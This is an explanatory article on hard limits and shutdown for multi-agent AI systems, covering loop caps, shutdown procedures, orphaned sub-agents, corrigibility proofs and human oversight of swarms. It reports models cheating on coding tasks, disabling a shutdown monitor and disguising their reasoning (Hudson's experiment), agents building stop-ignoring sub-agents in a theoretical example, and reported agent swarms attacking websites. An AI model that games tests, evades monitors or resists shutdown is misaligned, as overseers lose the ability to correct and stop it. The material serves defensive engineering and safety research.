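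The code can instead attach a hop count to each message, which goes up by one each time an agent responds to a message by sending another. The code refuses to deliver any message whose count exceeds a maximum. Internet routers use a similar count to discard data packets that travel in circles. The code has to set the count itself, since an agent under the attacker's influence could reset it. A hop count limits the length of a chain, as a depth limit does in a tree. If every recipient forwards a message to three others, eight hops still allow 9,840 messages, so the original request also needs a cap on the total number of messages it can cause.

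Some attacks use up a resource that the limits don't count. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher asked two agents she didn't own to remember all their conversations with her, and they kept a growing file for her. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until the owner confirmed that the email server had stopped working. The agents did not warn the owner how much storage they were using. A quota for each sender would have limited this, while a cap on turns or tokens would have had little effect.

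An attacker can also use a shared limit to lock out other users. Suppose all users share a daily budget of $500 and each run is capped at $5. An attacker who makes 100 runs reach their cap uses up the whole budget for that day. With an additional limit of $20 per user, the attacker would need 25 accounts to do this. Restricting who may start recurring jobs or conversations between agents would also have blocked the request that set off the nine-day relay.

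### A check before deployment

Developers can look for missing limits before any real user or attacker finds them. Hou and colleagues recommend a turn or step limit for every agent run, caps and timeouts for retries, and a maximum size for message histories and other stored data. The following procedure tests whether those limits work:

1. **List every loop.** Include retries, evaluators that request another attempt, agents that message each other, sub-agents, programs that resume stopped runs, scheduled jobs and background processes.
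2. **Name the hard limit that covers each loop.** Write down its value and where the code sets it. If the entry would be "the model stops when it has finished", the limit is missing.
3. **Force the loop never to finish.** Replace the model with a fake one, a short program that returns prepared outputs. It costs nothing per call, so a test can run through thousands of turns.
4. **Confirm that everything stops.** Compare the number of calls with the number the limits should allow, then look for processes and jobs that are still active.

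Each loop needs a test that keeps that loop running. In NVIDIA's function, for example, the retry loop repeats only if the fake model keeps returning empty output. If the fake model always returns a tool call, the function returns normally and the retry loop never runs. The table gives tests for an invented system that writes and reviews code.

| Loop | How the test keeps it going | Limit that should end it |
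|---|---|---|
| Agent and its tools | the model always requests another tool | 20 model calls |
| Retry after unreadable output | the model always returns empty text | 3 attempts |
| Writer and reviewer | the reviewer never approves | 5 rounds |
| Delegation | every agent asks for another sub-agent | 10 sub-agents in total |
| Waiting for a tool | the tool never returns | 60 seconds |
| Scheduled work | every job creates a new job | 20 jobs an hour |

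The fake model should vary its wording and its tool arguments. Otherwise a repetition check may end the run before it reaches the hard limit, leaving that limit untested. The test program also needs its own deadline, after which it kills the run and reports a failure. Without that deadline, a missing limit will leave the test running forever.

A developer can calculate the expected number of calls by multiplying the caps of nested loops. If an evaluator may start three runs of 10 model calls each, the count should stop at 30. A count of 60 means something is repeating the work, perhaps a library that automatically retries failed calls. The developer should then remove the limit temporarily and run the test again. If the test still passes, something else ended the run and the limit may not work.

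The test should use the same settings as the live system, because a cap set only in the test configuration doesn't protect users. The test is worth repeating after every framework update, which can change the defaults.

A final check has to allow for agents that wake up later. For example, OpenClaw by default starts a turn for each agent every 30 minutes so the agent can look for new work. A test that watches for only five minutes after the run stops would miss a conversation that resumes at the next scheduled turn.

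## Stopping agents that are already running

When an agent reaches a hard limit or a person presses Stop, usually only that agent's loop ends. Any sub-agents, background programs, scheduled jobs or requests to outside services it has started can continue.

### The order of a shutdown

A complete shutdown has six steps:

1. **Block new work.** The code that creates agents refuses every further request from this run, including requests to resume a finished agent.
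2. **Withdraw authority.** The code refuses new actions with effects outside the sandbox.
3. **Signal every agent.** The code sends the stop to each agent on its record of the run.
4. **Settle actions in progress.** The code lets each action finish, cancels it or undoes it.
5. **Save the work.** The code stores partial results and a list of anything it could not settle.
6. **Confirm.** The code looks for agents, processes and jobs that are still active, and kills them.

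Blocking new work has to come first because the tree of agents may still be growing. Suppose each agent checks for a stop signal every two minutes and then passes it to its sub-agents, so the signal moves down one level every two minutes. If the lowest agents create new sub-agents at the same rate, the signal never reaches the bottom. The growth ends at once if the code checks a single stop flag before it creates any agent. If the code running each agent also checks the flag between steps, the stop reaches the whole tree within two minutes, however deep it is.

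Killing every agent immediately is the fastest way to stop them, but it can leave work half-finished. If an agent is renaming a function in 40 files and the surrounding code kills it after 25, the program no longer runs. A 30-second grace period might let the agent finish, but it would also let a harmful agent continue. Withdrawing permissions first reduces that danger. However, cleaning up can require permissions, for example to cancel an order. Having the surrounding code do that cleanup is safer than leaving permissions with an agent that somebody has just decided to stop.

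| Action in progress | What the code can do |
|---|---|
| Edit to a local file | restore the saved earlier version |
| Unfinished database transaction | cancel it, which leaves the data unchanged |
| Long-running program | ask it to exit, then kill it after a deadline |
| Job on an outside service | cancel it with the service, using its job number |
| Email or payment already sent | record it, so that a person can send a correction or request a refund |

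Sometimes it isn't obvious what a safe stop would be. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent that is told to stop while it is constructing a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. The developer therefore has to define the stopped state for each kind of task before the run starts.

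### What keeps running after a stop

A sub-agent that keeps running after its parent has ended is an orphan. Claude Code runs sub-agents in the background by default. In an interactive terminal, a sub-agent waits for all the nested sub-agents it started. When a developer's program runs Claude Code without an interactive terminal, a sub-agent waits only for those it started in the foreground. According to Anthropic, a background sub-agent may then outlast its parent, in which case it reports to the main conversation. A background sub-agent can also leave a shell command running after its own turn ends.

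If each agent keeps the only list of its sub-agents, that list is lost when the agent stops, which makes orphaned sub-agents hard to find. The code can instead record every agent and process under a single ID for the whole run, so that it can find them all even if an agent in the middle of the tree has crashed.

Killing an agent doesn't remove the schedule that launches it, because the schedule sits outside the agent's loop. At the next scheduled time, a new agent starts with fresh counters. The code has to disable the schedule before it kills the agent. As a second safeguard, each job can check before starting whether it is still allowed to run.

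A retry queue can also restart work. Many services keep tasks in a queue, and a worker program confirms each task when it is done. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, the queue treats the worker as crashed and gives the task to another. The same thing happens when an agent is killed in the middle of a task, so unless the task is marked as cancelled, the queue will reissue it, perhaps several times.

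The replay can repeat actions as well as reasoning. If the first agent sent a payment just before the code killed it, the second agent may pay again. A unique number on each payment prevents this, as it does for budget transfers between machines, but only if the bank's system checks the number.

Outside services may keep working on an agent's requests after the agent stops, because they haven't received a cancellation. For example, if an agent asks a mailing service to send 10,000 emails over the next hour, ending the agent doesn't stop the emails. To cancel them, the code needs the service's job number, which it may never receive if the agent stops after sending the request but before reading the response. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing a reference number and saving it before sending the request, if the service supports looking up jobs by that number.

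The confirmation step has to outlast the longest of these delays. If the queue waits an hour before it replays a task, the code should check again after a little more than an hour.

### Retiring a whole branch

L3M, Amazon's agent system, stops an agent by changing the tree rather than ending a process. An idle agent is only a set of stored records, and a background program wakes it when mail arrives or a timer runs out, so killing its process would stop it only until the next message. To stop an agent permanently, L3M retires it. This deletes its working directory and its grant (the record of what it may do), so nothing can run as that agent again. The grant also contains any timers the parent set, so they are deleted too.

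If the agent has sub-agents, L3M retires all of them too, starting with the deepest. If something interrupts the procedure, every remaining agent still has its parent, so the code can find the remaining agents and continue. The agents' work and logs remain, and a person can examine them later.

L3M can restore local files that an agent edited, because it saves the earlier version of each one. It can't undo a web request or anything else that has left the computer. Performing an action and recording its result are also separate operations, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a crash between them leaves the log without the result of an action that may have happened.

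In Claude Code, only a stop by the user prevents Claude from restarting a sub-agent. If Claude sends a message to a sub-agent that the user stopped, Claude Code blocks the message and notifies Claude that the agent was cancelled. The user can still resume the agent by hand, after which Claude's messages can restart it again. If Claude stopped the sub-agent, a later message from Claude can restart it without the user's involvement, which is convenient when Claude halts a worker to correct its course.

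When a background sub-agent asks for permission, pressing Escape denies that one tool call, but the sub-agent keeps running. A user alarmed by the request might press Escape and believe that the sub-agent has stopped.

A developer who builds on any of these products should test whether stopping a parent agent also stops everything it started. To do this, the developer can start a parent with two background sub-agents, have one of them launch a long shell command, then stop the parent and check whether the parent, both sub-agents and the command all stop.

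The code also has to specify who may stop an agent. Cai and colleagues propose that only an agent's direct parent or the main agent at the top of the tree may do so, which keeps sub-agents from stopping their siblings. Read strictly, this rule means that if an agent in the middle of the tree crashes, only the main agent can stop the sub-agents it created. Letting every agent stop all its descendants would fix this, and Cai and colleagues' prose explanation of the rule does allow it.

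Orders from outside the agent tree also need to be checked. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent that defers to legitimate authority from a submissive one that follows any instruction, including a malicious one. An agent that halts whenever a web page contains the word "stop" is easy to disable, which matters if its job is to watch for attacks. The paper describes designing agents that accept correction from the right people and still resist misuse as an unsolved problem. For stop commands, the surrounding code can avoid much of this problem by accepting them only through a separate channel that requires a login, and never from text that the model reads.

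### Why an agent might build sub-agents that do not stop

Everything so far relies on code that agents cannot get around. Soares and colleagues asked what happens when an agent is capable enough to disable its stop button, or to build new agents that have none. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and they list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

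1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It creates sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

"Corrigibility" models the agent as maximising a score, called utility. The function *U*<sub>N</sub> scores the normal task, and *U*<sub>S</sub> scores how well the agent shuts down after somebody presses a shutdown button. The agent gains by preventing the press if shutting down scores lower than carrying on, and by causing the press if shutting down scores higher.

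One proposed solution, utility indifference, adds a correction so that the agent expects the same score in both cases. For an action *a*, the correction is

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | pressed; *a*]

where E means the expected value. The agent no longer gains by paying any cost to influence the button. But Soares and colleagues prove that it also won't pay any cost to make its sub-agents stoppable. They imagine an agent that writes software to control machinery on a building site. The table adds invented numbers to their example.

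| | Machinery obeys the stop | Machinery ignores the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Expected *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Expected *U*<sub>S</sub> if somebody presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 99 | 1,100 |
| Corrected score if somebody presses it | 99 | 100 |

The agent gains one point by writing software that ignores the stop button, because that software is slightly quicker to write. It should lose 1,000 points for this if the button is pressed, but the correction cancels the whole loss. The agent therefore chooses the software that ignores the button, and would do so however large the penalty was.

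If the fourth requirement took priority over everything else, an agent might use all its resources repeatedly checking that its sub-agents could still be stopped. Soares and colleagues left open how much of its resources an agent should be willing to devote to this.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a different approach, which lets the agent refuse any correction, such as a shutdown request, without losing anything. The agent therefore has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent a correction. Its reward for each action is the value the action would have if the agent refused corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them, so it does best by doing the task normally and accepting corrections. To cover sub-agents, Hudson extends the refusal option to corrections of any agent it creates, directly or through other agents, and adds a penalty for creating an agent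 that resists correction. This penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by creating one.

The proof for sub-agents assumes a known list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents. Hudson suggests that, for now, the list could contain actions that train a neural network to pursue a goal that makes it resist correction. Such a list would miss most of the failures described above, such as a background script that keeps running but has no goal and does not resist correction. Hudson does note that an agent may block a shutdown as an unintended side effect, and that serious damage can happen before anyone asks for a stop.

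Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and the prompt warned that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, although they still cheated in about nine out of ten runs. The result is encouraging for prompts that take almost no effort, but the test did not involve sub-agents, and a model may not follow its prompt.

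### A guarantee for agents that create agents

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a guarantee that does cover sub-agents. The agent has five separate objectives, and their weights ensure that each safety objective outranks the task:

1. wait for a person's approval before acting
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid irreversible effects
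5. do the task

Every new agent receives an exact copy of these objectives. The theorem then puts an upper limit on the chance that, over a fixed number of rounds, the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The limit depends on how accurately the system has learned the objectives and how well it plans.

The top objective rewards waiting for a person before every action, so a tree of 156 agents would produce a constant stream of requests. Nayebi proposes practical measures for each objective, but says those for honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens. Extending them to agents that use tools for hours requires richer training data.

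The theorem also covers only very short-sighted agents. Let *γ* be the discount factor, which means that a reward one round later counts only *γ* times as much. The theorem requires each safety margin, the amount by which a safety objective outweighs the objectives below it, to exceed

2*M* · *γ*/(1 − *γ*)

where *M* is the maximum total reward in one round. The smallest margin is less than *w*, the weight of the fourth objective. *M* is more than 4*w*, because the three objectives above it weigh more. The condition therefore requires 8*w* · *γ*/(1 − *γ*) < *w*, so *γ* must be below 1/9. An agent like that gives almost no weight to anything several rounds away, which rules out most of the long projects for which people build agent trees.

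The limit weakens quickly as the run gets longer. At *γ* = 0.1, it includes the factor (10<sup>*T*</sup> − 1)/9 for *T* rounds, which is 11 for two rounds and 11,111 for five. Unless the errors in learning and planning are tiny, the limit exceeds 100% within a few rounds and no longer guarantees anything. This is a weakness of the proof, and such agents may behave better than it guarantees.

### What a check in advance can establish

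An attacker may overwrite the objectives of an agent or one of its sub-agents. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever misbehave. For any program *P*, it is possible to build an agent that runs *P* and does something forbidden only if *P* finishes. A checker that was always right about such agents could also determine whether any program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

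This result rules out a test that works for every agent over unlimited time. It does not prevent a developer from proving facts about a particular agent, or about agents built in a restricted way, as Eisenach and colleagues do with permissions in L3M.

Checking an agent's safety becomes manageable over a fixed number of steps. Nayebi shows that a randomised procedure can then do it in a reasonable time, without revealing anything about the agent except whether it is safe. A hard limit on the whole run sets the number of steps. If the code ends every run after 200 steps, the check only has to cover those 200 steps.

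That reasoning holds only if nothing the agent started continues after the run ends. An agent that creates a scheduled job at step 199 can cause effects long after the period the developer checked. An advance check is therefore meaningful only if the shutdown process confirms that nothing the agent started is still active.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets a more modest goal. It specifies when an agent must not try to prevent a shutdown request, because the appropriate behaviour may depend on the circumstances. It also drops the requirement that an agent never cause a request, since encouraging its own shutdown may be good when its actions would lead to catastrophe. This seems right for agent trees, because most developers would want a main agent to cause a shutdown by alerting a person when it notices hundreds of unexpected sub-agents.

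### Whether people can oversee a swarm

Davenport proposes outlawing large swarms because he estimates that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. He also thinks the danger rises with the number of agents. Besides the Hugging Face incident, he cites reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the code-sharing site RubyGems and broke into a German programming site in May 2026.

A ban based on the number of agents would be easier to enforce than most rules about AI behaviour, because an inspector can count agents without understanding what they do. But Davenport doesn't say how many agents would trigger the ban, and a company could split 1,000 agents into 112 groups of nine or fewer. The ban would also cover swarms that can do little harm because they never leave a sandbox.

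The number of agents one person can follow depends on how many of the agents' actions a person must check. Suppose each agent acts once every five minutes and a person takes 30 seconds to check an action. That person can check every action of ten agents, which happens to be close to Davenport's figure. If only one action in 100 needs checking, the same person can cover 1,000 agents. The dispute is therefore largely about whether software can pick out the actions that need checking.

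Eisenach and colleagues think it can. Like Davenport, they start from the premise that human attention does not grow with the number of agents, and they conclude that people should be left out of most decisions. In L3M, agents may freely take actions that the system can undo or whose reach it has limited in advance. For any other action, a reviewer model with no tools discusses the proposal with the agent, and they may find a reversible way to do the same job. If they don't, a person is shown what the action would do, instead of a line of code, and decides whether to allow it.

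Hudson's experiment provides some evidence that one model can monitor another. The monitor read the models' written reasoning and detected cheating in nearly every run where it occurred, even though the models tried to disguise their reasoning in about one run in six. But the models cheated in nearly all the runs, so the test provides little evidence about rare misbehaviour or false alarms. The models also often disabled the monitor, which shows that it must run where the agents can't reach it.

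False alarms become a problem at scale. If 10,000 agents take 100 actions each and a monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000, people receive 1,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, and a tired reviewer may approve a request they should have refused.

The Hugging Face incident does not settle the dispute. According to Krishnan, OpenAI was not running its usual monitors on the agents' reasoning during those tests, so the incident does not show automated monitoring failing on a large swarm. He also describes language models as easily misled by each other's messages. That is a problem whenever agents monitor other agents, since the monitor has to read what they write. A monitor built on a different model, with no tools and no way to reply, would be harder for the agents to recruit, but they could still fool it.

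Davenport's limit applies more to noticing a problem than to stopping it. One person can't follow 1,000 agents, but can stop them all with one command if the code has a complete record of the run and blocks new agents first. Large swarms therefore need automatic alarms and hard limits, because people will miss problems, and a stop command that works without anyone finding the agents one by one.

### The legal duty to provide a stop

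Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include many of those used for recruitment and credit scoring, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only writes software would usually not count as high-risk.

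The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, describes an amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 14 does not cap turns or sub-agents, or explain how a stop should pass down a tree of agents. But the phrase "safe state" sets a standard that would be hard for many current designs to meet. If a recruiter stops an agent that screens job applications and its background sub-agents keep sending rejections, the system as a whole has not halted. Automated monitors can help the person in charge, but Article 14 requires oversight by people, so a provider could not rely only on agents to monitor other agents.
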